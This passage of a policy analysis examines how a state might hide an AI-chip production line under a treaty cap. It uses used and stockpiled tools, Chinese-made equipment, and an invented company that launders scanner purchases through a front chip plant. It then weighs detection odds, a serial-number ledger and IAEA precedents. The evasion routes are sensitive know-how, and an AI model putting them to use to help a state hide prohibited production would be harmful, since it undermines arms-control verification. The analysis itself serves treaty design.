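The used market therefore mainly supplies machines that would have raised few questions anyway. Many MEMS plants buy 15-year-old etchers, for example. Second-hand tools still help the builder of a hidden line, because they can supply the line's ordinary machines without any toolmaker seeing the full list of equipment. The builder would then need only a few hard-to-obtain machines from elsewhere.

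Those ordinary machines were harder to find in 2026. *“신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회* (김현민, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that the AI boom had pushed waiting times for new tools beyond a year and sent more buyers to the used market, including new plants in India and Vietnam. Chinese chipmakers had long used second-hand machines to make up for export restrictions. A shortage raises prices, which would be a bigger problem for a commercial plant than for a government building a secret one.

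### The Korean chipmakers' halt on sales

In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the largest potential sellers of used machines, had stopped selling them. Three dealers told the newspaper that the companies had been storing the machines in warehouses since 2022, according to Mobile World Live. One source said the companies worried that machines would reach China and cause trouble with Washington, and another said some Chinese buyers were reselling equipment to Russia.

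Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China* reports that the two companies stopped selling used equipment to Chinese entities, while Asia Economy's *Samsung and SK Hynix Halt Sales of Used Semiconductor Equipment* reports that they stopped selling it worldwide. Samsung said it followed US export rules, and SK Hynix declined to comment.

Samsung seems to have since resumed selling its tools, at least the older ones. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Selling 100+ Tools from Xi’an and Korea* (2026) cites Korean press reports that the company had opened public bidding on about 123 idle machines, 86 of them at its memory plant in Xi'an, China. Most are for the 90- to 65-nanometre generations, and some handle 200 mm wafers. They include deposition, etching, heat-treatment, cleaning and inspection tools. There is no similar report about SK Hynix. 김현민 writes that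 both companies increasingly reuse machines they would once have sold, in older production lines and in chip packaging, so part of their remaining reluctance to sell is commercial.

The Xi'an machines are a particular problem for verification because they are already in China. If a Chinese plant bought one, no foreign customs service would record the sale, and a mature tool going to an unlisted MEMS firm would normally need no US licence either. The two companies could also sell the machines they have stored since 2022 at any time.

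### The EUV prototype and the trade in parts

China's attempt to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner is the most ambitious known use of second-hand equipment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not made a working chip.

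The team recruited Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML and gave some of them identity cards in false names. Around 100 recent graduates took apart and rebuilt components from EUV and deep-ultraviolet machines while a camera filmed each desk. The project salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using chains of intermediaries to hide the buyer. Two sources also described export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

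The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main obstacle is the optics. ASML's mirrors come from the German company Zeiss, and the Chinese researchers have struggled to match them.

Much of this account rests on a few anonymous people, and nobody has published a photograph or measurement of the machine. Triolo (2026), in *Innovation under Pressure*, an American Affairs article based partly on unnamed industry contacts, thinks it highly likely that the team has produced some EUV light, although the observers he consulted had seen no independent proof. A few of them believe that a prototype had existed for almost two years and had already gone to SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by the Shenzhen city government, to develop a production process around it. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*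 (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cautions that Beijing has overstated equipment breakthroughs before, but that objection is weaker here because Beijing had not announced the machine. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) judged that the machine would change little in the near term.

The prototype does not imply that a complete EUV scanner reached China, a question US officials and ASML argued about in 2026. According to Triolo, an EUV machine could reuse a deep-ultraviolet scanner's wafer and mask handling systems, precision stages, temperature control and much of its software. It could not reuse the optics, because a deep-ultraviolet scanner focuses light through lenses and an EUV scanner needs mirrors in a vacuum. The team therefore had good reason to buy old scanners that anyone could sell legally and whose sale would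 not have looked like an EUV purchase.

Parts are harder to trace than whole machines, and far more of them are for sale. SurplusGLOBAL's online marketplace lists more than 200,000 parts and about 2,000 machines. The company had dismantled about 60 used tools for parts by February 2026 and planned to dismantle 200 to 300 during the year.

Second-hand parts would be most useful to a hidden line for keeping existing scanners running or improving them, as Chinese plants have reportedly done with older ASML machines. Building a scanner from such parts is far harder. China's effort to build an EUV scanner involves thousands of engineers across many companies and institutes and, according to Reuters, had yet to make a chip. The trade in parts therefore weakens the toolmaker's service log as evidence much more than it weakens the list of installed machines.

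### Stockpiles bought before an agreement

A state could also buy what it needed openly before the agreement took effect, as Chinese chipmakers have already done ahead of export controls. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and of ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" the equipment and spare parts they had bought early. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes both executives and concludes that many of the machines were probably still waiting for installation.

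Even a small share of such purchases could equip a hidden line. Chinese buyers bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024. If they had left 5% of it uninstalled, the unused machines would have been worth $1.9 billion. Triolo estimates that SMIC has enough ASML deep-ultraviolet scanners to make roughly 70,000 advanced wafers a month in its two main Shanghai plants. A surplus of about 7% would be enough for a line making 5,000 wafers a month.

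A stockpile does leave records, because the toolmaker knows what it shipped. Inspectors could work out how many machines they still had to find:

machines to find = shipped − seen in place − re-exported − scrapped with proof

Suppose a toolmaker has shipped 350 scanners to a country. Inspectors see 330 of them in plants, export papers account for five and scrapping records for nine, so six are missing. Two or three would be enough for the 5,000-wafer line, so even an account that is 98% complete could miss enough scanners to equip it. The calculation has to include every shipment since the toolmaker's first relevant sale. An agreement that counted only purchases made after signing would reward whoever bought most during the negotiations, which could take years.

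States would be more likely to declare stockpiles if doing so had few drawbacks. An agreement could let a chipmaker keep lawfully bought machines in crates with numbered seals that inspectors check each year, and treat only undeclared machines as violations. Without a rule like this, a plant that had bought tools early for ordinary commercial reasons would have a motive to hide them.

An operator with a three-year stock of spare laser and water-system parts would place none of the orders that might alert a toolmaker. Photoresist is harder to store because it degrades, commonly within about a year. A line running on stockpiled machines would therefore still need regular deliveries of it from abroad, unless a Chinese supplier could provide it.

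### Chinese etchers, deposition tools and metrology

A machine made in China for a Chinese plant involves no export licence, foreign customs entry or visit from a foreign engineer. Its Chinese maker has sales and service records, but a state hiding a chip production line could control them.

Chinese toolmakers have advanced furthest in etching. Triolo reports that AMEC, the country's leading etching specialist, had more than 5,000 etching chambers in use at the end of 2024 and that Naura, which makes the broadest range of Chinese tools, claims 3,000. One machine usually has several chambers. US controls cut the memory makers YMTC and CXMT off from American tools, so both turned to domestic suppliers, which gained experience in volume production that they would not otherwise have had. YMTC now has an advanced memory line that Triolo describes as fully domestic. Flash memory depends more on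 deep etching than on fine lithography, so such a line is easier to equip than one for processors.

Triolo also says that Chinese deposition, cleaning and metrology tools work well with multi-patterning. His evidence is most detailed for etching. His claim about metrology needs the most caution, because a hidden 7-nanometre line would depend on accurate overlay tools. SiCarrier says its equipment is in most of China's advanced plants. But an executive at another large toolmaker said that, as far as he knew, neither SMIC nor Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, had adopted it in production.

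Foreign-owned plants may also start using Chinese tools. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating AMEC's etchers for their factories in China. Both companies denied testing them for that purpose.

Naura, like Jiangsu Leadmicro, supplies both solar and chip plants, so its deliveries to solar factories are routine. Industry sources told CSIS that Naura's solar and battery businesses bring in about 18% of its revenue.

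Estimates of the domestic share of China's equipment purchases vary even for past years. For 2023, CSIS calculated a share of 9.6% by value and cited a Bernstein estimate of 15%. It found that the domestic tools were almost all for older nodes. According to Triolo, officials have asked chipmakers, through unwritten guidance from late 2025, to equip new capacity with at least 50% domestic tools. They typically reject proposals that fall short, though they are more lenient about advanced nodes. He expects that by 2028 every new plant in China will be able to meet that level, but this forecast gives little information about the machines already installed.

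### The Yuliangsheng scanner

Lithography is the most important exception to China's progress. The leading domestic immersion scanner comes from Shanghai Yuliangsheng Technology, which SiCarrier and another Chinese company own equally. SMIC was validating the scanner in early 2026, probably for the 28-nanometre generation. Triolo thinks the eventual goal is 7 nanometres or below, which fits with the American Enterprise Institute's report that the scanner was tested on 7-nanometre work. SMIC did not need the scanner urgently because it already had enough ASML machines for its critical layers.

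Triolo suggests that Chinese firms could be mass-producing immersion scanners by mid-to-late 2027 if reliability and yields improve. CNAS is more sceptical, arguing that lithography tools take years to become commercially viable, that chipmakers struggle to fit new tools into their processes, and that China still depends heavily on foreign equipment.

Each side's estimate supports its policy argument. Triolo thinks US controls have failed and have sped up Chinese toolmaking, while CNAS wants tighter controls, which make more sense if China still needs foreign machines. Past delays support the sceptics. China's 2015 industrial plan called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, an older Chinese lithography company, planned to finish a 28-nanometre scanner in late 2022, but the first such machine reached SMIC only in summer 2025. A similar three-year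 delay would move Triolo's date to 2030.

A hidden line could use Chinese scanners before they were commercially viable, because its owner would not need to make a profit. If a domestic machine exposed 150 wafers an hour, little more than half the speed of ASML's, and worked productively 30% of the time, a line of 1,000 wafers a month would need two such machines and a line of 5,000 would need seven. This uses the same method as before, with 40 immersion exposures per wafer. The owner could therefore make up for slow scanners by using more of them, but poor alignment could ruin most of the chips. SMIC's tests matter because they would show whether the machine can align repeated exposures well enough for 7-nanometre chips.

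A treaty that capped chip output might itself free scanners for a hidden line. At present, SMIC and Huawei's partners would want every good domestic machine for their own production, but under a cap they would have less work for some of the machines and the engineers who run them.

### How fast domestic tools erode the records

The 50% target would weaken verification less than it seems to. If a hidden line needs 100 machines and inspectors have a 5% chance of questioning each foreign one, independently of the others, the chance that they question at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of foreign machines.

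| Foreign machines in the line | Chance that inspectors question at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 0 | 0% |

Replacing the first half of the foreign machines with domestic ones does little to help an operator avoid suspicion, but replacing the last ten helps a great deal. In practice, the type of machine also matters, since a scanner would attract far more suspicion than a furnace. China's toolmakers are replacing furnaces, etchers and cleaning tools first, so scanner records, which matter most, are likely to remain useful longest. But a line that already had scanners from a stockpile could use domestic tools for nearly everything else, leaving inspectors very few foreign machines to ask about.

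Evidence from 2026 suggests that foreign records of ordinary etching, deposition and cleaning tools are already a poor guide to what a Chinese plant contains. Records of immersion scanners should remain useful until at least 2028, and perhaps until 2030 if Yuliangsheng has the usual delays. They could become unreliable before 2028 if the hidden line needed only a few scanners and its owner accepted low yields. Records of EUV scanners should remain useful for longer than those of immersion scanners.

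An agreement meant to last beyond then would need Chinese toolmakers to declare the serial number and destination of each machine they sold. AMEC and Naura already publish totals, which inspectors could compare with the machines they found in declared plants. Imported components would offer another check, because a Chinese toolmaker that still relied on foreign lenses or sensors could not build more scanners than it had bought sets of those parts for. This could help inspectors estimate how many scanners existed but not where they had gone, because the parts would be shipped to the toolmaker.

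## A worked case that combines the records

Northlake is an invented Chinese company that makes television panels. Its government has agreed to cap AI chip production and has asked Northlake to hide a chip line in a spare hall. The line starts 5,000 wafers a month and copies SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process, so it needs no EUV scanner. It needs two immersion scanners, on the middle estimate given earlier, and perhaps 98 other machines. It will also use photomasks, photoresist and spare parts for as long as it runs.

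### What Northlake buys and who would know

Northlake would choose a route for each tool based on how hard the tool is to explain and whether a Chinese company makes a good version. The percentages in the table are invented and represent the chance that someone outside the Chinese government notices the purchases and asks questions.

| Route | Machines | Records | Who could see them | Chance of notice |
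|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, through a front | 2 immersion scanners | Dutch licence, customs entries, ASML's installation report and service log | Dutch officials, Chinese customs, ASML | 30% |
| New, in Northlake's name | 6 overlay and inspection tools | Customs entries, installation reports, perhaps no licence | Exporting country's customs, Chinese customs, the toolmakers | 20% |
| Used, from plants in China | 3 dry scanners, 4 epitaxy and gate-deposition tools | Private invoices, perhaps a parts order later | Sellers, brokers, sometimes the toolmakers | 15% |
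| Chinese-made | 85 etchers, furnaces, cleaning tools and others | Chinese makers' sales and service files | Those makers and the Chinese government | 2% |

A declared chip plant with a good reason to order the scanners acts as the front. ASML installs them there, and independent engineers later move them to Northlake. Northlake is missing from the foreign records, which all name the chip plant. It could repay the plant by overpaying for display driver chips, which a panel maker has to buy anyway. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare payments with customs data. It lists shell companies as a way around these checks, but a real supplier would be better cover.

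Northlake orders the overlay and inspection tools itself because second-hand ones are scarce and Chinese ones are less proven. This is the only route that puts its name and address in foreign records. The toolmakers' engineers would find instruments for 300 mm wafers in a factory that handles sheets of glass, but Northlake could explain this by saying it was starting a micro-OLED line.

Wasil and colleagues argue that a warning should be early as well as reliable. A Dutch licensing officer could raise a question before a scanner left the Netherlands, whereas ASML might first notice a missing scanner at its next service visit to the chip plant. By then the hidden line could be running, and at the yield assumed earlier it could make another 1.5 million chips for each year the warning was delayed.

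### Why the chances do not simply combine

If the four routes were independent, the chance that someone noticed at least one of them would be:

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.98) ≈ 53%

Here pᵢ is the chance of notice on each route, and the symbol ∏ means that the terms in brackets are multiplied together.

Counting the scanners' records separately would give a higher, more optimistic figure. If the licensing officer, a customs analyst and ASML each had an independent 30% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and the total for all four routes would rise to 77%.

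That calculation is wrong because all three would be relying on the same false buyer's name. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the chip plant is a convincing front, in which case each of the three has only a 10% chance of noticing. If it is unconvincing, each has a 90% chance. The average for each is still 30%, but the chance that at least one notices is now:

0.75 × (1 − 0.9³) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.1³) ≈ 45%

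| Assumption about the scanners' three records | Chance that someone notices the scanners | Chance for all four routes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 66% | 77% |
| All depend partly on how convincing the front is | 45% | 64% |
| All stand or fall together | 30% | 53% |

Wasil and colleagues compare a set of verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. But a false name for the buyer leaves the same hole in the licence, the customs entry and the service log, so a fourth record that repeats the name, such as an insurance certificate, would help very little.

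The four routes aren't independent either. The same planners run them all, and the Chinese government could order both its customs service and its toolmakers to keep quiet. Shared names therefore make the first discovery less likely, but they make later ones much easier, because investigators can search every other record for the chip plant's name once anyone exposes it as a front.

### One offender among 2,000 plants

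Noticing something odd at Northlake is useful only if inspectors can tell it apart from oddities at honest plants. As an illustration, suppose that a country has 2,000 display, solar and MEMS plants, one of which hides a logic line. A test of their purchase and service records flags the offender 95% of the time, which is far better than the combined chances above, and wrongly flags 1% of honest plants. It would produce about 20 false alarms (1,999 × 0.01). The probability that a flagged plant is guilty would be:

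0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 19.99) ≈ 4.5%

If the test caught the offender only 64% of the time, a flagged plant would have a 3.1% chance of being the offender. Both figures assume that an offender exists, which inspectors would not know. If there were a 10% chance that at least one of the 2,000 plants was cheating, a flagged plant would have about a 0.5% chance of being a cheater. A government that published the list of flagged plants as evidence of cheating would almost certainly be falsely accusing most of them.

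Follow-up checks can quickly raise the probability that a plant is making logic chips. Suppose inspectors first ask the toolmaker whether the plant's orders fit its products, and get an unsatisfactory answer for 80% of offenders and 20% of honest plants. They then ask the plant for contracts, floor plans and production logs, which leave the question unresolved for 70% of offenders and 10% of honest plants. Finally, they visit the plant, and report a logic line at 90% of offenders and, by mistake, at 1% of honest plants.

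| Stage | Honest plants still under suspicion | Chance that the offender is still under suspicion | Probability that a remaining plant is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 20 | 95% | 4.5% |
| After the question to the vendor | 4 | 76% | 16% |
| After the document request | 0.4 | 53% | 57% |
| After the visit | 0.004 | 48% | 99% |

The third column shows that nearly half of the offenders flagged at the start would escape under this method, because each check that a plant has to fail before inspectors go further gives an offender another chance to avoid detection. If inspectors instead visited all 21 or so flagged plants, they would catch the offender 86% of the time, and a plant where they reported a line would have an 81% probability of being guilty. Since 21 visits are affordable, inspectors should use the vendor's answer and the documents to decide which plants to visit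 first, and shouldn't drop a plant because its papers look good.

The 57% is also too high if the vendor only repeats what the plant told it. Northlake would give the vendor and the inspectors the same story about headset screens, so the vendor's answer would add little to Northlake's.

Governments already make checks like these. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme investigates arms exports before licensing, between licensing and shipment, and after delivery, according to Wasil and colleagues. The 1997 Additional Protocol lets IAEA inspectors visit some nuclear sites, normally with at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, according to a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2020). Northlake could hide documents in a day, but it could not remove two immersion scanners and the machines around them.

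### A ledger by serial number

A ledger of individual machines would not depend on the buyer's name in the original sale. It would turn the earlier count of stockpiled machines into a permanent account, which a treaty body would keep for each type of tool:

shipped = declared in use + scrapped + resold + unexplained

The toolmakers would supply the left side from their sales files. The plants would supply most of the right side, and inspectors would check it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, outlined a similar scheme, with regular accounting of advanced chipmaking machines at both upstream companies and chip plants. The scheme also includes inspections for undeclared machines. Baker calls it hypothetical, not a policy suggestion.

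Suppose the chip plant that fronted for Northlake has bought 12 immersion scanners and declares nine in use, one scrapped and two resold. The totals balance, so an inspector without serial numbers would see nothing wrong. With serial numbers, inspectors would count a resale within the country as settled only when the new owner declared the same machine. Nobody has declared these two, so they would be unexplained. If the plant instead claimed all 12 were in use, a visitor would count only nine, or ten if the scrapped one was still there.

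Northlake could also claim to have scrapped the missing machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, closes this loophole for AI chips. Under the treaty, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction, and nobody may sell salvaged parts without permission. The same rules would suit scanners, since Northlake could use parts from a scrapped one.

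Some tricks would leave the ledger balanced. The chip plant could keep the scanners and process Northlake's wafers on them, as SMIC may do with its connected buildings. Northlake could also attach the serial plate from a scrapped machine to a working one. Inspectors would miss this unless they compared the plate with the serial numbers stored in the machine's modules and software.

Clerical mistakes would create many innocent gaps in the ledger. If 2% of entries were wrong, a ledger of 350 scanners would have seven unexplained machines, few enough to investigate one by one. A ledger of 20,000 tools of all kinds would have 400, and inspectors would again have to find one offender among many honest plants. A treaty body should therefore begin with scanners, then add overlay tools. ASML's count of its EUV machines in 2026 suggests that a vendor can supply its records quickly when the fleet is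 small.

### How well nuclear export reporting has worked

The Additional Protocol's export reports are the closest working precedent for such a ledger. States must file them within 60 days of the end of each quarter, even if they have no exports to report. An item shipped on January 1 might not appear until late May, but that delay would matter little for a scanner that took months to install.

*Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) describes how the agency uses the reports. Its analysts compare one state's exports with another's imports, and both with public trade data. If the trade data suggest an export that a state did not report, the agency can ask the state in writing for clarification and may request access to a site. The reports also give the agency some information about countries that have not adopted the protocol, because supplier states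 that have adopted it must report their sales to those countries.

This system records the export, whereas a chip-tool ledger would also record what happened to the machine afterwards. The agency comes closer to that with nuclear material, for which it matches the sender's report of each shipment with the receiver's. Such matching became possible between nuclear-armed and other states after 1974, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union promised to report their exports.

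Goodman and Stern say that cross-checking the reports has helped detect anomalies and start investigations, and that timelines built from trade data have sometimes contradicted other information the agency had received. Goodman worked for the US State Department and Stern for Brookhaven National Laboratory, so they knew the system well but were not independent observers. They name no country for these successes, and outsiders cannot tell how often the reports changed the agency's conclusions. Their account is moderate evidence that export reports are useful for asking questions, but weak evidence that the reports alone would expose a secret plant.

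The protocol's equipment list is out of date. It still reflects the nuclear suppliers' control list of the mid-1990s, which the suppliers have since amended 13 times. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, recounts that a committee set up in 2005 considered an update among other proposals, met six times and could not agree on a single recommendation. A list of chipmaking tools frozen in 1997 would not mention immersion scanners, which reached the market in the mid-2000s. An AI agreement would need a technical body that could amend its list without a new negotiation. Scher and colleagues let their treaty's technical body propose changes to definitions, though the United States and China could each veto them.

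Voluntary reporting has worked worse. The agency's report for 2022 listed 35 states and the European Union as participants in an older voluntary scheme, but few had sent anything. Goodman and Stern think mandatory reporting had replaced the scheme, so the poor response may be due more to duplication than to reluctance to report.

The protocol's equipment list also leaves out most goods with ordinary uses, although Iraq's secret programme had depended on them. *States' reporting of Annex II exports (AP)* (Sevini, Chatelus and colleagues, 2014) points out that other licensing records could help the agency if states were willing to share them. A similar list for chips would cover Northlake's two scanners but miss most of its etchers and furnaces.

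Mayhew quotes Richard Hooper, an IAEA official, distinguishing during the protocol's negotiation between items that prove a process and items that only hint at it. This distinction would help decide what belongs on such a list. Tritium implies that there is nuclear material somewhere, while beryllium does not, because a weapon designer can do without it and it has other uses. Similarly, an immersion scanner in a television factory is close to proof of chip production, while a plasma etcher is closer to a hint.

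For Chinese-made tools, the more useful precedent is a separate list of 15 activities, most of which involve making equipment or special materials, such as centrifuge rotor tubes. Each state must declare the scale of these activities every year for every location. The declarations by Chinese toolmakers suggested earlier could follow this model, and the same rule could bind American, Dutch and Japanese firms. Inspectors could then, at least in principle, add the 85 domestic machines at Northlake to the ledger.

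### What AI-agreement proposals say about chipmaking tools

Most proposals for AI agreements pay more attention to chips than to the machines that make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals and credits only two with export controls on chipmaking equipment. That count is slightly low, because one of the other six, a report by Scher and Thiergart, also recommends such controls. The comparison has no category for a register of machines already in use.

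Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors visit chip plants and estimate the most chips each could make from its number of lithography machines or its floor area. Counting lithography machines would work at Northlake if inspectors thought to visit it. Floor area would not, because a television-panel factory is very large even if it makes no chips. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that customs data miss locally made chips, and the same is true of locally made tools.

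Scher and Thiergart propose registering key production sites, monitoring them continuously and tracking critical components such as EUV scanners. They think this would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years, depending on the extent of monitoring and whether other ways of making chips become practical. SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process already makes chips without EUV. Even a complete register of EUV scanners would not include Northlake. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes watching for the construction of new chip plants, which would also miss a production line inside an existing factory.

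The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the strictest rules for tools. Its definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment includes deposition, etching, metrology and packaging tools as well as lithography. Member countries could sell or transfer this equipment only if the treaty's technical body authorised and tracked the transfer. Sales to non-members would normally be refused. Sales between or within member countries would need the approval of the executive council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Read literally, the draft would require a Chinese toolmaker to get American consent before delivering an etcher to SMIC for AI chips, and Applied Materials to get Chinese consent before supplying Intel.

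Both governments would find that hard to accept, and Northlake could get around it. The treaty defines the equipment by what it makes, and leaves sales of tools for other advanced chips unrestricted among members. Northlake would say that its overlay tools were for headset screens. A definition based on what a machine can do would remove that excuse, but would also mean tracking many honest purchases. The treaty also requires a register with serial numbers, updated every 90 days, but only for AI chips. Extending it to scanners and overlay tools would turn it into the ledger described above.

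### Whether a covert plant could make frontier chips

Koopmanschap and Barten write that covert plants cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such a plant would be too large and complex to build in secret, and that this will probably remain true for some years. They expect the barrier to weaken as AI developers learn to do more with less computing power, since a smaller plant would then be enough to break an agreement. But they argue that a hidden data centre would be harder to find than a hidden chip plant, so the search for data centres would fail first.

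The claim is sound for a secret copy of TSMC's best plants. Those plants depend on EUV scanners, and nobody has shown that China has one in production. Finished accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which Koopmanschap and Barten say only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce, and advanced packaging, which TSMC dominates. Northlake's logic chips would be useless for AI until someone supplied the memory and packaged it with them, and inspectors could trace the purchases for those steps too.

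It is much less convincing for a line at SMIC's level. Fedasiuk and Torres judge that China's several hundred deep-ultraviolet machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic chips in 2026, which Huawei will package into accelerators. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that SMIC had already run tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips. These plants are known, so they do not establish that anyone could hide one, but they do show that the process works without EUV and that China has engineers and machines that a government could move. Koopmanschap and Barten base their claim on a general point about size and complexity, and do not estimate how small a working line could be.

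Chips also don't have to be at the frontier to matter, because agreements would probably limit computing power, often measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator. Suppose Northlake makes 1.5 million working chips a year, and each accelerator uses two of them and does only a tenth of an H100's work. A year's output would equal 75,000 H100s, or 30,000 if the yield were 20% instead of 50%. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves say that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a year of Northlake's chips could go into a facility that might never be found.

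A state willing to divert its own chipmakers' scanners and staff and to accept poor yields may be able to make logic chips at a display, solar or MEMS plant, although nobody has published evidence of such a line. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips as smaller amounts of computing power come to matter. Waiting until then would be a mistake, because a scanner that changes hands before tracking begins may have no reliable history to record.
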